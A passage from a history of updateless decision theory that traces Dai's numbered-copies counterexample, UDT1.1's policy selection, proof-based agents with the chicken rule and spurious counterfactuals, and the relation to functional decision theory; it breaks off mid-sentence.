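Nesov did not think the principle was new. In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he described it as ordinary expected-utility maximisation applied "to a choice of strategy as a whole" instead of to individual decisions. He also noted that an agent might have to act in a huge number of possible situations. When it calculates its action in one of them, it can't be sure what it will calculate in the others, but it needs to know this to work out the expected utility of its current action. Nesov classed this as uncertainty about logic, and therefore as something for the mathematical intuition to handle.

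In another discussion that year, Nesov again described updateless decision theory as the choice of a whole strategy. Yudkowsky preferred Dai's version because it made the correct decision locally and didn't require the agent to choose a strategy once and for all. Nesov answered that each local decision should find the best overall solution given the other local decisions. He said these decisions had to be coordinated, which was possible only through their common algorithm and the logical dependencies between them. Dai objected that nobody knew how to calculate such dependencies, except in simple cases such as identical agents.

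In the comments on his post, Dai also considered a rule that chooses a whole policy. With enough time and computing power, the agent's creator could have written a giant lookup table with the best output for every input that S might receive. Under this rule, S should work out the table's output for X and return it. Dai presented this as a separate idea and wondered how it was related to the theory in his post.

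A commenter tested the table on counterfactual mugging. Suppose the creator follows causal decision theory and Omega made its prediction before the creator began to write. The creator will think that the table cannot affect the prediction, and so will enter a refusal to pay. Dai agreed that S would then refuse. Comparing whole tables was not enough to make the agent pay, because the creator still had to judge what would follow from writing each table.

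Dai often explained UDT1's solution to a problem as finding the best function and returning that function's output for X, as he did with the driver's random strings. He later wrote that he had assumed the best function would somehow emerge from choosing the best output for each input, since UDT1 accounts for the logical correlations between its instances. In February 2010 he published an apparent counterexample.

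## The numbered copies and the repair called UDT1.1, 2010

In Dai's counterexample, Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and tells each copy its own number. Each copy picks option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they pick different options and nothing if they pick the same one. The copies run the same program S and have the same preferences, so their interests don't conflict.

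Most people would find an answer quickly. One reader paired 1 with A and 2 with B, thought his copy would probably come up with the same pairing, and picked A. Dai replied that the problem wasn't supposed to be hard. He wanted to know whether an agent could solve it just by working out what its own output implies about its copy's output, since UDT1 relies on this kind of inference.

### What copy 1 can infer about copy 2

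Copy 1 receives the input "1" and compares returning A with returning B. This requires knowing what S(1) = A implies about S(2), the other copy's output. Dai considers both possible answers.

Suppose that S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. The rules treat the two options alike, so S(1) = B should imply S(2) = B. Copy 1 then expects a match whichever option it picks, so it values both at $0.

Now suppose that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By the same symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Both options then appear to be worth $10, so copy 1 might as well pick A. But copy 2 reasons the same way from the input "2", finds the same tie and also picks A. Both get nothing, and because both picked A, the implication they relied on is false.

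The difficulty remains if probabilities replace the implications. Suppose each copy assigns probability q to the other picking A, regardless of its own choice. Then A is worth 10(1 − q) and B is worth 10q. If q is more than ½, both copies pick B, and if it is less than ½, both pick A. At exactly ½, the options are still tied. The copies succeed if copy 1 expects copy 2 to pick B and copy 2 expects copy 1 to pick A. UDT1 has no rule that produces these differing expectations, though some readers argued that a suitable mathematical intuition would produce them.

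Another reader rejected the appeal to symmetry, because being copy 1 is not the same as being copy 2. This is a fair objection to part of the argument, since S can respond differently to the two numbers and must do so for the copies to win. Dai's argument shows that UDT1 fails if its mathematical intuition treats the two numbers alike, but not that every possible intuition must treat them alike. Dai called the problem an "apparent" counterexample. He suspected that Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory had the same fault, but said he didn't understand that theory well enough to be sure.

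### Choosing a policy before using the number

Dai's repair, UDT1.1, changes the order of work. When the program receives an input X, it

1. puts X aside;
2. goes through every input-output mapping it could implement, and works out the logical consequences of each for the world programs it cares about;
3. picks the mapping S* with the best consequences;
4. returns S*(X).

The numbered copies have four mappings to compare:

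| Policy | Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | A | A | $0 |
| S₂ | B | B | $0 |
| S₃ | A | B | $10 |
| S₄ | B | A | $10 |

S₃ and S₄ tie, and the agent picks S₃, say because it comes first in the list. Copy 1 looks up its number in S₃ and returns A. Copy 2 runs the same program, so it also picks S₃ and returns B.

UDT1 also ran into a tie, and both copies broke it in the same way. UDT1 failed because the copies were choosing between outputs, so the same choice gave the same output. Two copies that choose the same policy can still return different outputs, because they look up different entries in it.

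The agent must break the tie without using its number. If each copy preferred the winning policy that assigns A to its own number, copy 1 would pick S₃, copy 2 would pick S₄, and both would return A. If each copy instead tossed its own coin to decide between S₃ and S₄, half the time they would choose different policies and return the same option, so they would average $5.

### McAllister's notation for the two rules

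McAllister writes the two versions of UDT so that they differ in only a few places. UDT1.1 needs one extra ingredient, a set I of the input-output mappings that the algorithm may be implementing, given its information.

| | UDT1 | UDT1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent supposes | It returns Y on input X | It implements the mapping f |
| Mathematical intuition | M(X, Y, E) | M(f, E) |
| Expected utility | EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E) | EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E) |
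| What it maximises over | Every output Y | Every mapping f in I |
| What it returns | The best output, Y* | The best mapping's entry for X, f*(X) |

Only two outcomes matter to the numbered copies, since their answers either differ or match. If utility is the amount each copy receives, UDT1 values returning A on input "1" at

EU₁(A) = 10 · M(1, A, differ).

The rules of the game don't determine this probability, because the payoff depends on both copies' answers. UDT1.1 instead uses M(f, differ), which the rules do determine. It is 1 for S₃ and S₄ and 0 for the other two policies.

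In other problems, M(f, E) is harder for the intuition to assign, because a predictor may be unreliable or a program with different code may respond to the agent's policy in some complicated way. UDT1.1 removes the agent's uncertainty about what its own program returns on other inputs, but the agent can still be uncertain about how the rest of the world will respond.

An agent that remembers f* need never calculate another expected utility, as McAllister points out, though it must first search through all the mappings.

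One reader doubted that an agent could put its input aside. In Dai's story, the agent hears its number before it hears the rules of the game. The reader argued that an agent given the number 1 has already seen it by the time it learns the rules, so it can choose only what its program returns on "1", not the whole function. Someone else answered that receiving an input is different from processing it. The program could store the number in external memory without looking at it, choose a function, and only then read the number.

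The two agreed that "input" should mean information the agent has not yet processed, and that whatever it has processed belongs to its program. So if copy 1 has already let its number influence its probabilities or preferences, it is no longer running quite the same program as copy 2, and Dai's argument that they will choose the same policy doesn't apply.

### Copies without numbers

The numbers matter because they give the copies different inputs. Suppose Omega leaves them out and puts the copies in identical rooms. A deterministic program now has only two policies, always returning A and always returning B, and both are worth $0. UDT1.1 can't do better than UDT1 here, because no deterministic program can make the copies disagree.

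Randomising helps if the copies' random choices are independent. If each picks A with probability p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so each gets

20p(1 − p)

on average. This is highest at p = ½, where it equals $5. With numbers they can have $10 for certain, so they would lose by randomising. And if identical copies in identical rooms also have identical random-number generators, their random choices will match and they will get nothing.

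Unnumbered copies find this game difficult, but they would always win if Omega paid them for matching, because both would pick the same option. The two games differ only in their labels, since swapping the names "A" and "B" for one player turns a match into a mismatch. Game theorists normally treat such games as the same. A later writer concluded from a similar pair of games that theories built around reasoning about copies will not lead to a tidy game theory. Numbered copies that compare policies find both games equally difficult, because two of the four policies win when Omega pays for a mismatch and the other two win when it pays for a match.

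Computer scientists call getting identical processes to act differently symmetry breaking, and it is a separate problem from getting them to agree. One standard method would work for unnumbered copies if Omega let them talk and gave them independent coins. Each copy would flip its coin n times and send the results to the other as a binary number. The copy with the smaller number would pick A and the other would pick B. If the numbers were the same, each would flip once more to choose. The overall probability of failure would be 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so with five flips each copy would earn about $9.84 on average. Without independent coins, talking would not help, because each copy would receive the same message it had sent.

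### When one mismatch pays more

In the original problem, the copies have to settle on one of two equally good policies. Years later, one commenter argued that UDT1 lacked more than a good way to break ties, using a version in which both copies prefer one of the mismatches. Each copy gets $20 if copy 1 picks A and copy 2 picks B, $10 if they do the reverse, and still nothing if they match. S₃ is now worth $20 and S₄ is worth $10, so UDT1.1 picks S₃ without having to break a tie.

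UDT1 still has to work out what follows from S(1) = A. The payoff is $20 if S(2) = B and $0 if S(2) = A, and copy 1 can't infer which will happen just from knowing that one mismatch pays more. The commenter was thinking of an agent that acts only on consequences it can prove, and such an agent has no obvious way to prove that returning A leads to any particular payoff.

If the agent guesses, it may do well. Suppose each copy thinks the other is equally likely to pick A or B. Copy 1 then expects $10 from A and $5 from B, while copy 2 expects $10 from B and $5 from A, so copy 1 picks A, copy 2 picks B, and they get $20 each. But if copy 1 is more than two-thirds sure that copy 2 will pick A, and copy 2 is more than two-thirds sure that copy 1 will pick B, each will do what the other expects, and they will get only $10 each. Their beliefs will be correct, as the umbrella carrier was right about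 itself when it settled for the worse of two consistent policies. UDT1 can reach the best result here, but whether it does depends on how it guesses, and Dai gave no rule for that.

The same can happen when the agent needs to match its other instance. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes someone who flips a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. This person also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose the agent assigns probability q to its program choosing $20 on the other side of the coin, regardless of what it chooses now. Taking the $20 is then worth 20q dollars and taking the $10 is worth 10(1 − q), so an agent with q below ⅓ takes the $10. A UDT1.1 agent compares the four possible policies, worth $20, $10, $0 and $0, and takes the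 $20 whichever way the coin lands.

The commenter who proposed the unequal mismatches also described a game in which the right action is even clearer. An experimenter puts two players in separate rooms, each with two buttons, and tells each player which button to press. The instructions may differ. If both players obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100, and if neither does, they get nothing. Obeying is better whatever the other player does, by $400 if the other obeys and by $100 if not.

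The commenter nevertheless thought that UDT1 could not solve this game. A UDT1 player told to press button 1 would look for a proof that the payoff is $500 if everyone who receives that instruction obeys it. But the other player may have received the opposite instruction, and the assumption doesn't cover how a player responds to that one. UDT1.1 can consider the policy of pressing whichever button the experimenter names, and that policy is certain to yield $500.

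His opponent in the discussion replied that a UDT1 agent would obey unless it thought its own obedience made the other player's less likely. The two were describing different agents, one that finds consequences by proof and one that assigns them probabilities, and Dai had not specified his mathematical intuition closely enough to show which one UDT1 was. The button game is therefore a weaker case against UDT1 than the numbered copies. In that problem, treating the other copy's answer as independent helps only if the two copies start with different expectations.

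### Different programs and different preferences

Dai called the repair straightforward only when all the agents already have the same program and the same preferences. In his example, the shared program ensures that whatever policy one copy chooses, the other chooses too, and that both go through the policies in the same order and so break ties alike. Two agents with different programs could also win if they happened to rank the policies in the same order, but neither agent could assume this.

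A reader illustrated the problem by replacing the numbers with playing-card symbols. One agent receives a spade and the other a club, and their programs differ. Each wants to assign A to whichever symbol comes first, but they may disagree about the order. One person suggested alphabetical order, which puts clubs first. Another thought spades conventionally came first, and a web search for the four suits in order returned 4,090 results starting with spades and 2,950 starting with clubs. If the other program chose its order with those frequencies, an agent that put spades first would win 58% of the time and average $5.81, not much more than it could get by tossing a coin. If the programs could exchange messages or read each other's code, they could easily agree on an order.

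Differences in preferences are harder to deal with. In another reader's variant, copy 1 dies if the answers match and copy 2 dies if they differ. Exactly one copy dies under every policy, so an agent that cares equally about both is indifferent among the four policies and can choose S₁, under which both pick A. Copy 1 then dies, so if it comes to care only about its own survival once it has read its number, it will want to pick B instead. The reader said he would choose at random so that his copy couldn't take advantage of him.

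The reply was that an agent that expects its input to change its preferences has even more reason to choose a policy first, while it still has the preferences it wants to act on. This is good advice for the original agent, but it doesn't help two agents who wanted different things from the start, because they never had shared preferences to base the choice on.

Dai had come across this limit eight years earlier. *SSA and game theory* (Dai, 2002) describes two copies of a person who each choose option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy they are. One copy wins the person a good television with option 1 and a worse television with option 2. The other wins a stereo with option 1 and a good television with option 2. For a single prize, the person would like the good television most and the stereo least, but they would rather have a good television and a stereo than two televisions.

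Suppose each copy considers only the prize it will win itself. It is equally likely to be either copy, so option 1 offers even chances of a good television and a stereo, while option 2 offers even chances of the worse television and a good one. Option 2 looks better, and the person ends up with two televisions. Dai had earlier suggested that a copy should think of itself as both copies. Each copy would then compare the pairs of prizes and choose option 1. Since the copies have identical inputs, this amounts to comparing the two policies.

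Dai stopped treating this suggestion as a general rule because of a prisoner's dilemma with amnesia. Two prisoners have each forgotten which one they are. Each serves one year if both cooperate and five years if both defect. If only one defects, he serves three months and the other serves ten years. A prisoner who thinks of himself as both will cooperate. But if the two have different utility functions, a prisoner who expects the other to cooperate can cut his own sentence to three months by defecting. Dai therefore turned to game theory, in which each player takes the other's choice as given. He noted that the copies choosing prizes might then have two stable arrangements, and said they could coordinate on the better one, either ahead of time or implicitly. UDT1.1 gives copies with shared preferences a procedure for doing this, but it doesn't specify whose preferences the prisoners should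 use.

In 2010, Dai drew a pessimistic conclusion from the numbered copies. He had hoped that agents with different preferences could reach a "good and fair" outcome if each pursued its own preferences while taking account of the logical correlations between their decisions. These correlations now seemed too weak to guarantee a good outcome even for copies of one agent, so he thought the general problem might be unsolvable. He suggested working from the top down instead, by specifying a fair way to merge the agents' preferences while also finding a way to get the agents to join.

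Another contributor, who had been working on that approach, answered that it was easy if the agents could transfer utility. He had given up on the case where they couldn't, because the literature offered a bewildering number of solutions and no clear winner. A different commenter proposed that agents could correlate their decisions by predicting each other, even if they had different programs. Dai did not see how mutual prediction could work at all, and asked how it would solve the numbered-copies problem.

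The example doesn't fully support his pessimism. The copies agree on which outcomes are best and only need a way to settle on one, which UDT1.1 provides. Agents with different preferences may disagree about which outcomes are best, and comparing whole policies doesn't resolve that disagreement. The example does show that adding logical correlation to individual choice isn't always enough to coordinate agents, even when they want exactly the same thing.

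## Whether reasoning about one's own program could save UDT1, 2010 to 2017

Dai's case against UDT1 depended on what its mathematical intuition subroutine would conclude about the other copy, but nobody had specified how that subroutine worked. McAllister used this gap to defend UDT1 in a LessWrong discussion in June 2010. In McAllister's formulation, the subroutine can be any function that gives each combination of input and output a set of probabilities adding up to 1. He argued that some UDT1 agents with such a function solve the numbered-copies problem, so nobody needs UDT1.1 to find an agent that does.

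### An intuition chosen to win

The intuition he proposed makes these predictions, where the amounts are what the copies win between them:

| Input | If this copy returns A | If this copy returns B |
|---|---|---|
| "1" | The other returns B: $20 | The other returns B: $0 |
| "2" | The other returns A: $0 | The other returns A: $20 |

Copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B, and they win. Each correctly predicted what the other would return. McAllister added that the intuition is also right about the options the copies reject. If somebody forced copy 1 to return B, copy 2 would still return B and they would get nothing, as copy 1 predicted.

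Nesov called this cheating. McAllister had started from the answer he wanted and assumed an intuition that would produce it. One can make a UDT1 agent take any available action, including the worst one, by choosing its intuition. For example, if copy 2 also expects the other copy to return B, both copies return A and get nothing, yet the probabilities still add up to 1.

McAllister looked for conditions that would exclude bad intuitions without mentioning which outcome is best. He proposed three:

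- The intuition is certain which history would follow from each output.
- The agent gets the utility it expects from the output it returns.
- If somebody changed the program's output on one input and left its other outputs alone, the result would be the one the intuition predicts.

In this game, 16 intuitions meet the first condition and are right about the copy's own output. McAllister checked these and found that only two meet all three conditions. One leads to A on "1" and B on "2", the other leads to the reverse, and both win.

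The conditions require each copy to predict the other's actual output and treat it as fixed, so an agent that meets them follows a locally optimal policy. This is enough in Dai's game because the locally optimal policies there are also the best ones. In the version where one mismatch has a higher payoff than the other, both mismatches still meet the conditions, so the agent may end up with the worse one.

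The third condition does more harm in Newcomb's problem if the predictor uses its own program. Interfering with the agent would not change the prediction, so an agent whose intuition met the condition would take both boxes. McAllister said he wouldn't be surprised to see a game in which the third condition ruled out every winning agent.

Nesov also objected to the requirement of certainty. Two intuitions meet the conditions, so neither the builder nor the agent can infer which outcome will occur, and a sensible intuition would not assign certainty to either. McAllister answered that the builder could break the tie by alphabetical order. But Nesov thought of the intuition as a general algorithm that calculates probabilities from the world program and improves with more computing power. The builder picks the algorithm and has to accept its results in each game. Nesov allowed that the algorithm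 might give one outcome a slightly higher probability, and that this might be enough for the copies to coordinate.

McAllister's example shows that Dai's game with numbered copies doesn't refute every agent that fits the UDT1 formula. This is a weak defence of UDT1, because the formula fits both good and bad agents. UDT1.1 also leaves its intuition unspecified, but its choice in Dai's game doesn't depend on a guess by that intuition.

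Dai wanted to know whether McAllister's conditions could help copies with different preferences. In his example, both copies get 0 if they choose alike. Otherwise, the one that chooses C gets 4 and the one that chooses D gets 5. Both outcomes in which the copies choose differently meet the conditions, and Dai saw no principled way to decide between them.

Nesov still hoped for a solution that compared only outputs. He granted that an agent choosing before it receives its number controls both copies, and said it was far from clear how a copy that has received one number could control a copy that has received the other. But two agents that were never the same program can face the same coordination problem, and he expected that problem to have a solution too. He also thought Dai had relied too much on symmetry. If copy 1 returns A, then "copy 1 returns B" is false, and a false statement implies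 anything, so the implications of the two outputs need not be symmetric.

### Replacing the intuition with proofs

An agent that acts only on what it can prove leaves its builder less room to choose the answer. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) describes such an agent, building on ideas Slepnev and Nesov had developed. The agent knows its own source code and the world program's, and it looks for proofs that a given output implies a given utility.

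To find them, the agent uses a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will eventually stop. With the oracle, the agent can check whether a statement has a proof in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Statements about programs can be translated into statements about numbers. An earlier version without an oracle searched for proofs up to a fixed length, but this limit was arbitrary because nothing in the world program determined it.

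A very easy choice shows what can go wrong. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, considers an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and keeps the amount it takes. The world program is simple, so there are proofs that taking the $5 yields 5 and that taking the $10 yields 10. The agent should find these proofs and take the $10.

In formal logic, however, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. If the agent takes the $5, then "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true, and so is "if it takes the $10, it gets a million." A proof that the agent won't take the $10 can be extended into a proof of either statement. Statements that are true only because the agent doesn't choose the option they describe are called *spurious counterfactuals*. An agent that finds a proof that taking the $10 yields nothing before it finds the real value will take the $5.

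Löb's theorem shows that this can happen even to an agent that had no prior reason to reject the $10. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that the agent takes the $5.

1. Suppose that P is provable. Then it is also provable that the agent doesn't take the $10, and hence that taking the $10 yields nothing.
2. If the agent finds that last proof before any other about the $10, it compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5.
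3. So if P is provable, P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, and the agent takes the $5.

The agent believes nothing false, and it still ends up with the smaller sum.

The second step requires the agent to know that its own search would find a proof of "taking the $10 yields nothing", if there is one, before any proof of another value. The agent can't know this about every option, since it could then prove by the same argument that it takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen concluded that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous.

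Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs were a problem for UDT. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) shows how someone else could exploit them. The agent checks a proof supplied from outside. If the proof is valid and concludes that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it solves the problem itself. A malicious proof searcher can give the agent a spurious proof that passes the check and makes the agent fail.

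Readers of Slepnev's first post suggested ways to recognise a spurious counterfactual, such as distrusting "if P, then Q" when the easiest way to prove it is to prove that P is false. Slepnev replied that he could defeat this test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

Another reader proposed giving the agent a tiny chance of acting at random, so that it could never prove that it would avoid an option. Slepnev answered that the agent's copies would then need correlated random choices, which is unrealistic in problems like the prisoner's dilemma. If only one twin defects at random, the other still cooperates, so a twin that conditions on its own random defection would conclude that defecting is better.

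### Doing whatever one provably won't do

Nesov had worked out a stranger remedy in April 2011. He put it as a rule: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." Slepnev's agent applies it before anything else:

1. If the formal system proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, find a utility that each action provably implies.
3. Take the action with the highest utility.

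Slepnev called the first step "playing chicken with the universe". If the system proved that the agent won't take the $10, the agent would take it, and the system would have proved something false. As long as the system proves only truths, no such proof exists and the agent never uses the rule. The rule still protects the agent, because nobody can prove that the $10 yields nothing by first proving that the agent won't take it.

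In Newcomb's problem, the system can prove from the world program alone that one box yields $1,000,000 and two boxes yield $1,000. If it could also prove that one box yields $42, the contradiction would let it prove that the agent doesn't take one box, and the agent would respond by taking one box. A system that proves only truths therefore assigns each action a single value, and the agent takes one box.

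The argument also works for a prisoner's dilemma in which the programs and payoffs are identical. In the comments, the model's developers said they had "no foothold at all" on games with unequal payoffs. They also had no good account of an agent that can simulate its predictor.

Benson-Tilsen thought the rule looked like deliberate sabotage of the agent's self-knowledge, and he wasn't sure that an agent able to rewrite its own code would keep it. Yet he proved that a simple kind of agent needs something equivalent. These agents go through the possible utilities of each action in a known order and record the first one they can prove. Such an agent's choice depends only on the true utilities and on the first utility it checks for each action. If it starts by checking whether the $5 yields 5 and whether the $10 yields 0, it takes the $5.

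The only search strategy that guarantees the best action, whatever the true utilities are, is to start every search at the highest possible utility, or at infinity if there is no highest. This has the same effect as playing chicken, because a proof that the agent won't take an action would lead to a proof that the action yields this utility, so the agent would take it.

Later versions drop the oracle and describe both agent and world in provability logic, a branch of modal logic with a symbol for "it is provable that". For each outcome, from best to worst, the agent looks for an action that provably leads to it, and takes the first one it finds. Because it starts with the best outcome, it needs no separate chicken rule.

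This agent can still choose the worse option if payoffs depend on what is provable. Suppose the $5 is always available, and the $10 option pays $10 unless it is provable that the agent won't take it, in which case it pays nothing. No such proof exists, so the agent would get $10 if it took the option. But the formal system cannot prove that no such proof exists, because that would prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed a consistent system of this kind cannot do. The agent can prove only that taking the $5 yields $5, so it takes the $5.

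### The numbered copies search for proofs

If Slepnev's agent is given an input and compares outputs, as UDT1 does, copy 1 looks for a proof of a statement such as "if S(1) = A, each copy gets $10", and copy 2 looks for proofs of the corresponding statements about S(2). The world program alone doesn't settle whether copy 1's statement is true, because the payoff also depends on S(2). But S(2) comes from a proof search whose results depend on S(1).

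Löb's theorem resolves this circle. Suppose the formal system could prove that S(1) = S(2). It could then prove the same things about both outputs, so the two searches would find the same values and the copies would return the same output. So if "S(1) = S(2)" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is provable. Each copy therefore finds a proof that A yields nothing and a proof that B yields nothing. They break the tie in the same way and get nothing.

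The chicken rule doesn't help here, because the system proves only that the outputs match. It never proves that a copy will avoid A or that it will avoid B.

Dai had considered the possibility that each copy's output implies a matching output from the other. For this agent, that is a theorem, because the program uses its number only to fill in the statements it tries to prove. Nesov had hoped that implementation details would break the symmetry. They could do so in a search with limited time, since the program might find a proof about "1" and miss the matching proof about "2". But a difference of this kind could also lead both copies to pick the same option.

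The argument doesn't depend on the payoffs, so it applies to other problems with two inputs. In the original umbrella example, without the neighbour, an agent that looks for proofs about its average payoff over all weathers and forecasts will prove that it does the same thing under both forecasts. It will then compare always taking the umbrella, worth 6, with never taking it, worth 5, and will always take it, even though following the forecast is worth 7. The problem is separable, so an agent that treated its output on the other forecast as fixed would have found the best policy.

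Comparing policies makes the search easy. If S returns A on "1" and B on "2", running the world program with those answers shows that each copy gets $10. The proof doesn't depend on how either copy reached its answer. The other three policies are just as easy to evaluate, and so are the four umbrella policies.

### False suppositions about a whole policy

An agent that compares policies doesn't have to predict its own other outputs, but it still reasons about things its program doesn't do. S implements only one policy, so three of the four suppositions that the copies consider are false. If the system could prove that S doesn't implement the policy "A on 1, B on 2", it could also prove that implementing this policy yields nothing. The argument about the $5 and the $10 then works with policies in place of sums of money.

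The agent therefore still needs protection, which a modified chicken rule can provide. If the agent can prove that it doesn't implement some policy, it should implement that policy. Both copies apply the rule before looking at their numbers, so both adopt the same policy. That would make the statement that S doesn't implement the policy false, so a system that proves only truths cannot prove that statement.

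Benson-Tilsen mentions a way to evaluate policies without supposing anything false. If the payoff depends only on what the agent does, and not on how it decides, the agent can calculate what another program would earn in its place. There is an ordinary answer to what a program following a given policy would earn, even if S follows a different policy.

He wanted to study the kind of reasoning by which an agent could recognise copies of itself, so he didn't use this method for his agents. To substitute a policy for the agent, someone must already know where the agent appears in the world. Nesov made a similar point about Slepnev's model, in which the chicken rule has much the same effect as replacing the agent with one that the formal system can't predict. He wrote that if we could find all the agent's instances in order to replace them, we would already have solved the problem. UDT1.1 doesn't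 help with this, since the agent has to find its instances whether it compares outputs or policies.

Using probabilities doesn't remove the false suppositions either. In the probabilistic version that Benson-Tilsen describes, the agent calculates expected utility conditional on the statement "My algorithm always follows policy π." A conditional probability is normally undefined if the condition has probability 0, and an agent that knows enough about itself may assign probability 0 to following some of the policies it is supposed to evaluate. The agent could have a rule of immediately doing anything to which it assigns probability 0, but in the framework he considered, the rule might only make the probability infinitesimal. He took this as a reason to develop a theory of logical uncertainty, for agents that haven't worked out everything their beliefs imply.

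The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raised a similar objection in 2018 to functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend. He pointed out that the theory requires an agent to suppose that a mathematical function returns B for an input when it actually returns A. Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition, and they call this the theory's main open question. Choosing a whole policy instead of a single output changes which function the agent supposes to be different, but it doesn't explain how to calculate those probabilities.

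### Beliefs that both agents can make true

The copies prove that S(1) = S(2), which is true partly because both act on it. Armstrong (2017) studies such beliefs in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. He defines a *linking* as a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach, such as "we will decide alike", and calls it *self-confirming* if the agents will make it true whenever both believe it.

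In a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents, the belief "we will decide alike" is self-confirming, because agents who hold it compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection and both cooperate. If they instead believe "we will decide differently", each expects to exploit the other if it defects and to be exploited if it cooperates, so both defect and the belief turns out false. Armstrong remarks that causal decision theorists can also be seen as accepting a self-confirming linking, namely that the other agent will maximise utility as if the two decisions were independent.

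Under his anthropic decision theory, an agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking. He describes the theory as a version of UDT for agents uncertain which observer they are. An agent reasoning causally would see no benefit in binding itself this way, but if the agents had a common ancestor, that ancestor would want all of them to do it.

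For the numbered copies, "we will pick the same option" passes Armstrong's test and "we will pick different options" fails, because either belief leaves the options tied and both copies break the tie alike. To pick different options, the copies need a more specific belief, such as "copy 1 picks A and copy 2 picks B". This belief is self-confirming, but so is "both pick A", and either one leaves the copies nothing to decide. Beliefs this specific amount to policies, so the agent still has to compare them by expected utility, as UDT1.1 does.

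Linkings are more useful for agents that are not quite identical. Armstrong's example uses Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of the first awakening. Each time, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. All profits go to a cause that she supports at every awakening. If she always buys at price x, the cause gains

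½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

on average, so she should buy for anything less than about 67p.

Now suppose that each time she wakes there is an independent 50% chance that she likes the coupon's colour and values it at 5p more. Her two awakened selves may then value the coupon differently. Armstrong shows that they can still rely on deciding alike if the price is below 67p or above about 72p. Between those prices, they act alike, with neither buying, only if they don't assume when deciding that they will. If they assumed it, the one who liked the colour could decide to buy while the other refused.

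The belief that they will decide alike thus holds only for some prices. Agents who differ more may also disagree about who should get most of the gains. Armstrong says that his theory is incomplete without an agreed method for dividing the gains. He assumes that such a method exists but doesn't specify it, because nothing in the Sleeping Beauty problem depends on it.

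## Policy selection separated from updatelessness, 2015 to 2026

UDT1 and UDT1.1 both judge options without updating on the input, but only UDT1.1 compares whole policies. In the mid-2010s, even people who worked on these theories tended to treat not updating and comparing policies as one feature. Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014, with a shorter version accepted at a 2015 conference) used "policy selection" to name what lets an agent resist a certain kind of blackmail. But comparing policies makes no difference in their blackmail case, as Soares later recognised.

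### Blackmail based on a prediction

In Soares and Fallenstein's *counterfactual blackmail* problem, an artificial agent has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher known for honesty obtains its source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. The virus stays inactive for a day after its release, and the agent can stop it only by sending the researcher $100 million. The researcher hates risk and will release the virus only if quite sure the agent would pay.

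Suppose the agent follows causal decision theory and learns that the virus is out. Paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so it pays. The researcher released the virus because they foresaw this. They would not have released it against an agent that would refuse, so such an agent loses nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein took this as a lesson about policies. Somebody designing an agent for such a world would compare "always pay" with "never pay" and choose "never pay". They argued that an agent that applies the best policy never does worse than one that finds the best action given its observation. A policy can always prescribe whatever action updating would recommend, but an agent that updates can't always follow the best policy. They called theories in which agents choose policies "updateless" and described choosing policies as one of the two ideas behind Dai's 2009 theory.

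But Dai's 2009 theory, which chose outputs, also refuses the blackmail. If S returns "refuse" when it learns of the virus, the researcher predicts this and never releases the virus, so refusing is worth $0 and paying is worth −$100 million. An agent that compares policies but takes the release as given will pay, because once the virus is out, a policy of refusing costs more than a policy of paying. Only the agent's response to one message matters here, so it avoids the blackmail by not updating, whether it ranks outputs or policies.

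By 2018 Soares had reached the same view. He remarked that he and others had credited policy selection with a lot that actually comes from not updating. He explained that agents refuse blackmail because of what refusal achieves in the world where nobody blackmails them, even though that world is impossible given their observations.

The other idea Soares and Fallenstein found in Dai's theory is that the agent should count a prediction of its output as a consequence of that output. They used *retro blackmail* to show why an agent needs to do this. The researcher now works from the agent's original source code, and the agent can rewrite itself after the researcher has obtained the code but before the researcher decides about the virus. A causal reasoner treats the researcher's model as running on old code that its present choice can't affect. Even a causal agent that chooses whole policies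 therefore pays. If it is sure that the model would decline to be rewritten, it expects blackmail whatever it does, and would rather lose $100 million by paying than $150 million by refusing. It would even give up $49 million to avoid being rewritten, although the rewrite could have prevented the blackmail.

### The published rule of functional decision theory

The 2017 paper on functional decision theory (FDT) kept these ideas but presented a rule that chooses an action. Yudkowsky and Soares write it as

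FDT(P, G, x) = the a that maximises E(U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

Here P is the agent's probability distribution, x is its observation, and G is a graph of what depends on what. The "do" stands for an intervention in which the agent sets the output of its own decision function to a in the graph and follows the effects, including those on anyone who predicts that function. The observation x is an input to the function, but the agent doesn't restrict its expectation to worlds in which it has observed x, so the rule is updateless. Like UDT1, it still ranks outputs for one input.

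Yudkowsky and Soares added in a footnote that, as far as they could tell, their preferred policy version differed from this one only in dilemmas with several agents. Slepnev disputed this in a forum discussion in 2018. He considered the published rule a step back from UDT1.1, though another reader pointed out that the paper had left policies out for ease of exposition and did not reject them. Slepnev then described one problem in three forms:

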